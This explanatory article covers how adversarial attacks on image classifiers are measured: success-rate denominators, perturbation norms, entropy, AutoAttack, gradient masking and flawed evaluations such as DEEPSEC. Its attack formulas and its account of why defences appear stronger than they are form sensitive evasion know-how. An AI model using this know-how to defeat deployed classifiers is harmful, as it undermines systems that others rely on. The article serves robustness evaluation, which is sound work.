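# Measuring how effective an adversarial attack is: success rate, perturbation size and prediction entropy

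## Adversarial attacks and the three measurements

An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input to a machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph slightly, and an image classifier names a different object even though a person still sees the same one. Attacks on spam filters came earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against linear filters to 2004 in its taxonomy of the field. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently worked out how to construct such inputs by gradient optimisation, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

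Three measurements describe how well an adversarial attack works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. The perturbation size is how much the attack changes the input. The prediction entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible classes when it receives the altered input. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed the three together in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, calling them success rate, degree of change and information entropy, because they judged the success rate insufficient on its own.

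### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network passes the list through its layers and produces one raw score for each class it knows. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

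Here z_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and that probability is the model's confidence.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit margin is the difference between the predicted class's logit and the runner-up's, and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 0.2 makes the predicted class 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable.

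*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses "logits" in this sense, for the input to the softmax. Wei and colleagues call that input the "prelogits" and the softmax output the "logits", so anyone checking a formula against their paper has to swap the terms.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model mislabels it, even though its true label has not changed. If an attacker repaints a 1 until it is a 7, a model that answers "7" has made no mistake. In their formulation, Wei and colleagues require that a human would put the original and altered images in the same class, and they treat a small perturbation as one way to meet this requirement. They also use "adversarial example" more loosely for every input that an attack generates, including those that the model still labels correctly.

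### Targets and access

An untargeted attack tries to make the model output any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to make it output a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, since an attacker could run a targeted attack for every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input. Because some target labels are much harder to reach than others, they evaluate their targeted attacks on a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the target was chosen.

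Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically only send inputs and read the answers. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker receives only the label. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. If the result also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer.

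An attacker's access to a model limits what they can measure as well as what they can do. A decision-based attacker can count successes and calculate the size of each perturbation. Computing prediction entropy requires the model's output probabilities, which the model's owner can see but this attacker cannot.

### Five attacks

Five attacks from 2014 to 2017, all white-box in their basic form, differ mainly in what they hold fixed and when they stop.

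Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function throws away everything except that direction, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. (For a targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.)

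Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If a score depends on n pixels with weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 3.9, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. They hypothesize that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

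Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it out. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

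The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount. As described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), it computes how each class probability responds to each pixel, changes the pair of pixels that would best raise the target class's probability while lowering the others, and repeats. The attack stops when the model predicts the target label, when the attack reaches its limit on altered pixels, or when no pixels are left to change. On handwritten digits, the paper reports a 97.10% success rate with an average of 4.02% of pixels altered.

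*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. If the boundary between two classes were flat, the shortest path to it would be perpendicular, and a simple formula would give its length. Real boundaries curve, so the method approximates the boundary as flat, steps to that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because this procedure can end exactly on the boundary, the method lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the true minimum, though Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. believe it comes close.

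The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but lets the attacker choose how decisively the model should err. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

In this expression, δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, Z is the logits, t is the target class, and c is a constant set by a search procedure. The function f is positive while another class's logit exceeds the target's, and it reaches its minimum of −κ once the target leads by the logit margin κ. At κ = 0, f reaches this minimum at the decision boundary, so moving the image further has no benefit. A larger κ requires more confidence in the target class, so the smallest change that meets the requirement can only stay the same or grow.

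These designs affect which measurement is informative. FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change in advance, so the useful measurement is how often they succeed. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack succeeds on 100% of images, even against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%. When the success rate is already at its maximum, the size of the change is more informative.

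### What the attacker wants

"Success" presupposes a goal. Papernot and colleagues list four, in this order:

1. Confidence reduction: lower the model's confidence in its answer, so that the class becomes ambiguous.
2. Misclassification: change the label to any class other than the original one.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce an input that the model assigns to a chosen class. The attacker need not start from a real image; a set of speckles that the model classifies as a digit will do.
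4. Source/target misclassification: take a specific input and force a specific label on it.

An untargeted attack pursues plain misclassification. "Targeted attack", as Wei and colleagues define it, means source/target misclassification.

No single number serves all of these goals. An attacker who wants only to reduce confidence may never change a label, in which case a success rate that counts changed labels would be zero. This goal is realistic, since NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain inputs to human analysts, and an attacker could cause a lot of trouble for such a system just by making it uncertain. Entropy would measure that uncertainty. When the attack uses speckles that the model takes for a digit, perturbation size can't be measured because there is no original image to compare them with.

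In source/target misclassification, increasing the perturbation can make a successful attack fail. Wei and colleagues applied FGSM to an image of a handwritten 1. The model still classified it correctly at ε = 0.05, but answered 7 at 0.1 and 8 at 0.2. An untargeted attack succeeds at both larger budgets, but an attacker who needed a 7 would have succeeded only at 0.1.

Even under the same attack goal and perturbation budget, one model can make more errors while another is more confident in its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM at ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits against two models. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

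### One image, measured three ways

An invented example shows what each measurement records. An attacker runs untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.1 against a three-class classifier, using a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale photograph of a cat. Every pixel can change by 0.1 without leaving the valid range.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.936 | 2.0 | 0.424 |
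| Dog | 1.0 | 0.047 | 2.2 | 0.518 |
| Fox | 0.0 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.057 |

The label has changed from cat to dog, so the image counts as one success. Each image counts only as a success or a failure. If the attacker tries 200 photographs that the model had labelled correctly and 150 of them change label, the success rate is 75%. If the attacker had wanted the label "fox", the same altered photograph would count as a failure.

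The largest change to any pixel is 0.1. The straight-line distance between the two images, taken over all 784 pixels, is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. These figures describe the same perturbation in different norms, so a size without a stated norm is close to useless. Wei and colleagues' degree of change is the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the original image. If the cat photograph has a length of 14 in the straight-line norm, its degree of change is 2.8 / 14 = 0.2.

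The entropy rises from 0.40 bits before the attack to 1.25 bits after it. The maximum for three classes is about 1.58 bits, reached when all classes are equally probable. Entropy after the attack is high because dog and cat are nearly tied, with a logit margin of only 0.2.

Suppose a different network, after an attack on the same photograph with the same ε, outputs logits of 1 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for fox. The attack again succeeds with a largest pixel change of 0.1, but the model is now 99% confident in "dog" and the entropy is 0.08 bits, well below the 0.40 bits that the first network produced for the untouched cat. Or suppose the first network's top two logits after the attack had been swapped, with 2.2 for cat and 2.0 for dog. The attack would have failed with the same entropy as in the table, 1.25 bits.

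## Attack success rate

Researchers use different sets of inputs as the denominator when they calculate an attack success rate, and this choice can change the result by 20 percentage points for the same model and attack.

### Which inputs to divide by

An untargeted attack succeeds on an input x with true label y if the change stays within the budget ε and the model gives the altered input x′ any label other than y. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) defines the success rate as the fraction of all test inputs on which the attack succeeds. Inputs that the model already mislabels count as successes even if the attacker doesn't change them, so an attack on a model with 90% clean accuracy has a success rate of 10% at ε = 0.

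*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calculates attack success rate as a share of the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* to separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary errors.

This version of the rate follows directly from two accuracies. Let N be the number of test inputs, A the clean accuracy and R the robust accuracy. The model labels A·N inputs correctly before the attack and still labels R·N of them correctly under it. The attack has succeeded on the difference, so

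success rate over initially correct inputs = (A·N − R·N) / (A·N) = 1 − R/A

The derivation assumes that R includes only inputs that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack. An attack can accidentally move an image that the model already mislabels into the right class, and if R includes that image, the identity no longer holds.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 30% on 1,000 inputs. It classifies 900 inputs correctly before the attack, and 300 of those stay correct under attack, so the attack succeeds on 600. The success rate is 600/900, or 66.7%, over the initially correct inputs. Over all inputs it is 70%, because the 100 original errors also count as successes.

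The gap widens for less accurate models. With a clean accuracy of 60% and the same robust accuracy of 30%, the rate over all inputs is again 70%, but the rate over initially correct inputs is only 50%. This lower success rate doesn't mean the less accurate model is more robust, since both models give 300 right answers in 1,000 under attack. The choice matters less when comparing two attacks on one model, because both versions of the rate rank the attacks the same way.

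Success rate alone is not very informative for attacks with no built-in limit on perturbation size, such as DeepFool, because an attacker who can change an image without limit should succeed 100% of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends reporting the perturbation size for these attacks. Alternatively, researchers can state a size limit and count any larger perturbation as a failure.

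### Targeted attacks

A targeted success rate counts only the inputs that the model assigns to the chosen label, and some inputs must be left out of the calculation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude images that belong to the target class and images that the model already assigns to it. In a test set of 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, 100 images belong to the target class. Including them could add up to 100 successes that the attack did not cause.

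Their eligible set still contains images that the model mislabels as a third class, so the formula 1 − R/A doesn't apply to their targeted rate. Robust accuracy can't be inferred from any targeted rate, because an attack that reaches its target on 20% of inputs may have produced other wrong labels on the remaining 80%.

### What a pooled rate hides

If an attack succeeds on 90% of images drawn equally from ten classes, it could be succeeding on 90% of the images in each class, or on every image in nine classes and none in the tenth. The difference matters to someone who mainly needs the model to recognise the tenth class.

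Uneven class sizes also distort a pooled success rate. One of the datasets that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use contains 17,411 images from ten image generators, and the task is to name the generator. Two generators account for about half of the images, so they would have about half of the weight in a pooled rate. Averaging the ten class rates gives each generator equal weight. In their targeted experiments, the researchers report both the average over target classes and the result for the hardest one, since some targets required much larger changes than others.

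Averaging success rates over several attacks can understate how vulnerable a model is. For example, three attacks might be tested on the same 100 images, all of which the model initially labels correctly. Attack A succeeds on images 1 to 40, attack B on images 31 to 70, and attack C on images 61 to 90. Their success rates are 40%, 40% and 30%. The average, 36.7%, is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the three at random and gives up if it fails. An attacker who tries each in turn until one works would succeed on 90 of the images.

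For a security claim, an input should count as broken if any attack breaks it. Adding an attack can raise this worst-case success rate but never lower it, so two worst-case rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same set of attacks.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate p measured on n independently drawn inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

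p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.9, the formula gives ±5.9 points for 100 inputs and ±1.9 points for 1,000. Here n is the number of inputs in the denominator of the success rate. If a model labels only 600 of 1,000 test images correctly and the rate is computed over those 600, n is 600.

The confidence interval formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack breaks all 100 images, the interval has zero width, yet an attack with a true success rate of 97% would break all 100 about one time in twenty.

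Comparing two attacks on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails are evidence of which is better. Suppose attack A succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images and attack B on 880. If A succeeds on every image that B does and 20 more, A is almost certainly the better attack on images of this kind. If A alone succeeds on 70 images and B alone on 50, the difference is still 20, but its standard error is √120, or about 11, so chance could explain it.

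An attack's success rate can vary between runs. PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, so two runs on the same images can break different ones. Researchers can report the mean and spread over several runs, or they can count an image as broken if any run breaks it. Counting any success is closer to what an attacker would do, but it can raise the rate a lot. If each run had an independent 30% chance of breaking a given image, the chance that at least one of ten runs would break it is about 97%. A success rate calculated this way therefore needs to be reported with the number of runs.

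### Why the measured rate is a lower bound

The success rate measured on a fixed set of inputs is a lower bound on the share of those inputs on which the model is vulnerable. Each successful attack produces an adversarial example, but an attack can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the search missed one.

This holds only while the budget is too small to change the true label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, and we would learn nothing about the model from that "success".

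Poor search settings are a common reason for missed adversarial examples. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, mention two published defences whose inventors had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. But more steps don't always help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss levelled off too low at every one. This weakens the argument by Mądry and colleagues that once the loss levels off, no other gradient attack would do much better.

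Faulty code is harder to spot. An iterative attack may find an adversarial example at step 40 but have an image that no longer fools the model by step 100. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples returned the image from the last step, so it recorded a failure when an earlier image had fooled the model but the last one did not.

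Gradient masking lowers the measured rate through the model itself. A model masks its gradients if they are useless to an attacker although its adversarial examples are still there. Croce and Hein show how the scale of the logits alone can do this. The usual loss in PGD is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

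The cat photograph from the earlier example has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. If all the model's logits are multiplied by 100, the ranking of the classes stays the same for every possible image, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But the probability of "dog" for this photograph is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero, and it stores the probability of "cat" as exactly 1. Every coefficient in the gradient is then zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original photograph.

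Croce and Hein observed the effect in a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Almost all of the model's gradient entries were zero, and PGD had very little success. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that a researcher runs without choosing any settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

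Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

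One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built to withstand changes in the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the untouched cat photograph, the loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75, and multiplying all logits by 100 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when the model predicts the wrong class. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

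The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 models, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

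Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 points. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, shows AutoAttack's robust accuracy for each defence next to the best known value.

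### Signs that an attack has failed

AutoAttack strengthens the search but provides little information about why it fails. Like software testers, Pintor and colleagues listed known faults and wrote an automatic check for each.

| Fault | What triggers the warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a simple approximation for that part's derivative |
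| Gradients are random or very noisy | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over many random draws |
| The code discards a success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
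| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack a model that includes the whole defence |
| The search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss function |

The researchers applied the checks to published defences that others had already broken, to see whether the warnings would have caught the mistakes. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had defeated years earlier, showed 95% robust accuracy under the original test. After the warning for unusable gradients went off, they made the attack work on the logits instead of the softmax output, and robust accuracy fell to 1%. The robust accuracy of an ensemble defence fell from 48% to 0% after they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100.

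The same experiments show why a single attack is a poor basis for a claim about robustness. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 99% against defensive distillation, while Auto-PGD with DLR left 0%. Against a defence designed to detect and reject adversarial examples, cross-entropy left 3% and DLR left 68%. Against a defence with a very noisy loss, they left 35% and 28%, but an attack that averaged out the noise left only 9%.

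Each of these figures comes from 100 test images, so a value near 50% has a confidence interval of about ±10 points. Sampling error of that size is far too small to explain a fall from 95% to 1%.

A warning doesn't prove that the model is weaker than reported. Pintor and colleagues also tested six recent defences, most of them from RobustBench, and on all six the attack failed for some images even with no limit on the size of the change. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable, but didn't show how low the true robust accuracy was. The absence of a warning doesn't prove robustness either, since the checks cover only known faults.

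### Success must not fall as the budget grows

The share of vulnerable inputs can't decrease as the perturbation limit ε grows, because an adversarial example within 0.1 of the original image is also within 0.2 of it. If the measured success rate does decrease, the attack is failing on some inputs where it succeeded with a smaller ε. FGSM is prone to this because it always takes a full-length step, which can jump over a region that the model misclassifies.

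In a sound test, the attack success rate rises to 100% as the perturbation budget grows. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that one black-box method's success rate rose from 27% at a budget of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

A flat curve passes the check but needs an explanation. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found almost no change in success against medical imaging models as the budget grew 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box success on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and black-box success between 75.5% and 79.0%. The paper takes this as evidence that success and perturbation size measure different things. A simpler explanation for the white-box results is that the attacks may already have been near their ceiling at 2/255, in which case tests with smaller budgets would show success rising with the budget. That wouldn't explain why black-box success stays below 80%,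 which may reflect a limit of the attack method as much as the strength of the models.

### Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC

Nearly all of these problems arose in the case of DEEPSEC, a platform in which Ling and colleagues re-implemented many published attacks and defences in a common framework so that researchers could compare them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, re-examined the code and results and advised researchers not to use the platform to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defences were correct. The numbers are now out of date for both attacks and defences.

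Carlini's clearest example concerns FGSM. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4%. Carlini reimplemented the attack, ran it on DEEPSEC's model and got 66%. FGSM is a one-line formula, so a gap this large suggests a bug in DEEPSEC's implementation. JSMA reached 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official implementation. For PGD, DEEPSEC reported 82.4% where Mądry and colleagues had reported 100%, but that comparison is looser because it uses earlier published results rather than a rerun.

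DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run had used a fresh sample of 1,000 images, sampling error alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so something else in the procedure must have varied too. With this spread, single runs of two equally good attacks could easily differ by 15 points, and many of DEEPSEC's rankings rested on smaller differences than that. But the spread doesn't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%, because 30.4% is close to the average of the 16 runs and 66% is almost five standard deviations above it.

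DEEPSEC also used inconsistent denominators. It generated adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested the defended models only on the examples that had fooled the undefended one. Against a network trained on PGD examples, LLC, a single-step attack that aims at the class the model considers least likely, scored 39%, and its iterative version, ILLC, scored 16.3%. These rates can't be compared, because LLC's covers only the 134 of its 1,000 images that had fooled the undefended model, while ILLC's covers all 1,000. DEEPSEC never tested the other 866 LLC images on the defended network. LLC succeeded with about 52 images and ILLC with 163, although the percentages make LLC, the weaker attack, look more than twice as effective.

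DEEPSEC never ran these attacks directly on the defended models, so its results measured transfer, although the paper presented them as white-box tests. Carlini accepted the tables only as evidence about transfer.

Carlini also criticised DEEPSEC for rating defences by their mean performance over all attacks, including attacks that measured their changes in different norms. He explained that a robustness of 60% would then mean that a defence stops 60% of attacks from an unrealistic attacker, who picks a norm at random and then picks a random attack for that norm. This attacker has a 50% chance of limiting the largest change to any pixel, a 45% chance of limiting the straight-line distance and a 5% chance of limiting the number of altered pixels.

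DEEPSEC's results failed the budget check, which requires that an attack's success rate not fall as its perturbation budget grows. On handwritten digits, an attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Anyone could have noticed this without running code, and it alone should have prompted a search for errors.

### Current practice

More recent evaluations guard against many of these errors. Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench tested 102 attack implementations against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every attack gets the same maximum number of passes through the network, so a method can't score better just by using more restarts. The software keeps the best image from the whole search, which fixes the fault Pintor and colleagues found in the common libraries.

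AttackBench also compares attacks across all perturbation budgets rather than at just one. It records the model's robust accuracy under each attack at every budget, combines the lowest values into a single curve, and scores each attack by how closely it follows that curve. This score, called optimality, is 100% when no other attack in the collection did better at any budget.

Unreliable code is still a problem. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD reached an optimality of 90.9% in one library, AdvLib, and only 26% in another, ART. These are not success rates, but they show, as DEEPSEC's FGSM did, that the name of an attack doesn't identify what a researcher ran. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Optimality also depends on which attacks are in the collection, since the reference curve is only the best result those attacks achieved. A stronger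 attack would lower the curve and could lower the scores of the existing attacks.

In their 2026 experiments on 192 trained networks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fixed the success rate at 90% and compared the networks by how large a change the attack needed to reach it. The usual procedure fixes the size of the change and compares success rates. They ran PGD for up to 5,000 steps, tuned the step size, and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label.

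## Perturbation size

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare networks by how large a change an attack needs, which requires a way to compare the sizes of changes. An altered image can differ from the original in thousands of pixel values. A norm reduces these differences to one number, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm used.

### The norms

Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one entry δ_i for each of the n pixel values. Most work on adversarial examples uses three norms:

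- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(Σ δ_i²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δ_i|.

L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is less common. The table shows all four measures for two changes to a 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 | 784 |
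| Five pixels change by 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 5 |

The second change is ten times as large as the first in L∞, but it is smaller in the other three norms, by about 20% in L2 and by more than 99% in L0.

Real attacks produce the same reversals. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) lists measurements for several altered CIFAR-10 images. One JSMA perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.18 and an L2 norm of 0.43, while one FGSM perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.66. The FGSM perturbation is smaller in L∞, the norm that FGSM limits, but larger in L2.

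The JSMA image also shows that tiny changes can inflate L0. JSMA is meant to alter only a few pixels, yet the listed L0 is 3,072, which is every colour value in the image. The changes total only 3.0, an average of about 0.001 per value, which is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Some conversion in the software probably shifted every value slightly, and L0 counts a shift of any size. An L0 figure for a colour image is also ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it counts pixels (1,024 here) or colour values.

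L0 is hard to minimise with gradients because it is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses L1 instead, adding a multiple β of the L1 norm to the Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, the attack resets every pixel value within β of the original and moves the others β closer to the original. This removes small changes, so the perturbation ends up in fewer pixels. With β = 0, the objective is the same as Carlini and Wagner's.

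Image resolution also affects how to interpret an L2 norm. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the L2 norm is at most ε√n, where n is the number of pixel values. At ε = 8/255, this maximum is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. An L2 norm of 2 is therefore a substantial change to the CIFAR-10 image but a slight one to the photograph.

### Degree of change

The degree of change that Wei and colleagues report is an average over the N images that the attack generated:

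DoC = (1/N) Σ ‖x′ − x‖_p / ‖x‖_p

Here p is 0, 2 or ∞. Their L0 example doesn't follow this formula. For an attack that alters 30 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, they divide by the total number of pixels and get 30/784 = 0.038. But ‖x‖₀ is the number of non-zero pixels in the original image, and the black background of a handwritten digit is all zeros. If the digit covers 150 pixels, the formula gives 30/150 = 0.2, more than five times as much. Anyone comparing L0 results with theirs needs to know which denominator they used.

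The formula also makes the result depend on brightness. The cat photograph has a length of 14 and a degree of change of 0.2. The same changes to a brighter image with a length of 21 would give a degree of change of 0.13. In L∞ the denominator is the value of the brightest pixel, which is close to 1 in most photographs, so the division has little effect.

Researchers also disagree about which images to include when averaging perturbation size. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) averages over successful attacks only, on the grounds that the size of a failed perturbation is meaningless. This is reasonable, but it makes the average depend on which images the attack succeeded on.

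### Fixed budgets and minimum perturbations

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, from minimum-perturbation attacks, such as DeepFool. Average perturbation size means something different for each type.

For fixed-budget attacks, the average perturbation size mostly depends on the budget, ε. With FGSM, the L∞ norm is ε for almost every image, whether or not the attack succeeds. PGD can produce smaller perturbations, but it maximises the loss without penalising size within the budget. If a researcher sets ε to 0.03, an average L∞ norm of 0.03 therefore reflects that setting. Minimum-perturbation attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so the size is a result of the attack.

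A researcher can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-perturbation attack by running it at several budgets and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. Zhang and colleagues did this with an L2 version of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Against the Inception v3 network, it succeeded on every image that the network had initially labelled correctly, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.80. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to find small changes, succeeded on 99% with an average of 4.91. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from how the Carlini-Wagner optimiser handles the penalty on size.

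An attack may not find the smallest perturbation that works, so the size it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. For the same reason, a measured success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability.

### From minimum perturbations to success rates

Let d*(x) be the minimum perturbation of input x in some norm. If d*(x) is greater than the budget ε, no attack can succeed on x. If it is at most ε, an adversarial example exists within the budget, and a perfect attack would find it. The best possible success rate at budget ε is therefore

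S*(ε) = the share of inputs with d*(x) ≤ ε

S* is the cumulative distribution of the minimum perturbation sizes d*(x). A real attack finds a perturbation of size d(x) that is at least d*(x), so its success curve cannot exceed S*. Inputs that the model already mislabels have a minimum of 0, and they raise the whole curve if the denominator includes them.

Suppose five images have minimum perturbations of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The best possible success rate is 20% at a budget of 0.5, 60% at 1, 80% at 2 and 100% at 4. The mean minimum perturbation is 8.5/5 = 1.7.

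Suppose a second attack finds the same changes for the first four images but fails on the hardest. The mean over its successes is 4.5/4 = 1.125, so it appears to need a third less change than the perfect attack, although it didn't find a smaller change for any image.

Zhang and colleagues tested two L∞ attacks on a version of Inception v3 trained on FGSM examples. FGSM succeeded on 6% of images, with an average L2 perturbation of 6.40. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, succeeded on 97%, with an average of 29.94. FGSM's average covers only the few images it could break, so it is misleading to compare the averages alone, which make FGSM look almost five times as efficient as BIM.

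The median avoids this problem if each failure counts as an infinitely large perturbation. It is then the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images, which is 1 for both attacks in the five-image example. But the median ignores how far the minimum perturbations for the harder images exceed it. If the two largest minima were both 50 instead of 2 and 4, the model would be much harder to attack on those images, but the median would still be 1.

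The mean does take account of every image, and it has a simple relationship to the success curve. In a plot of S* against ε, an image with minimum perturbation d remains unbroken from 0 to d, so it adds a strip of length d and height 1/5 to the area above the curve. The strips add up to the mean:

mean of d* = ∫₀^∞ (1 − S*(ε)) dε

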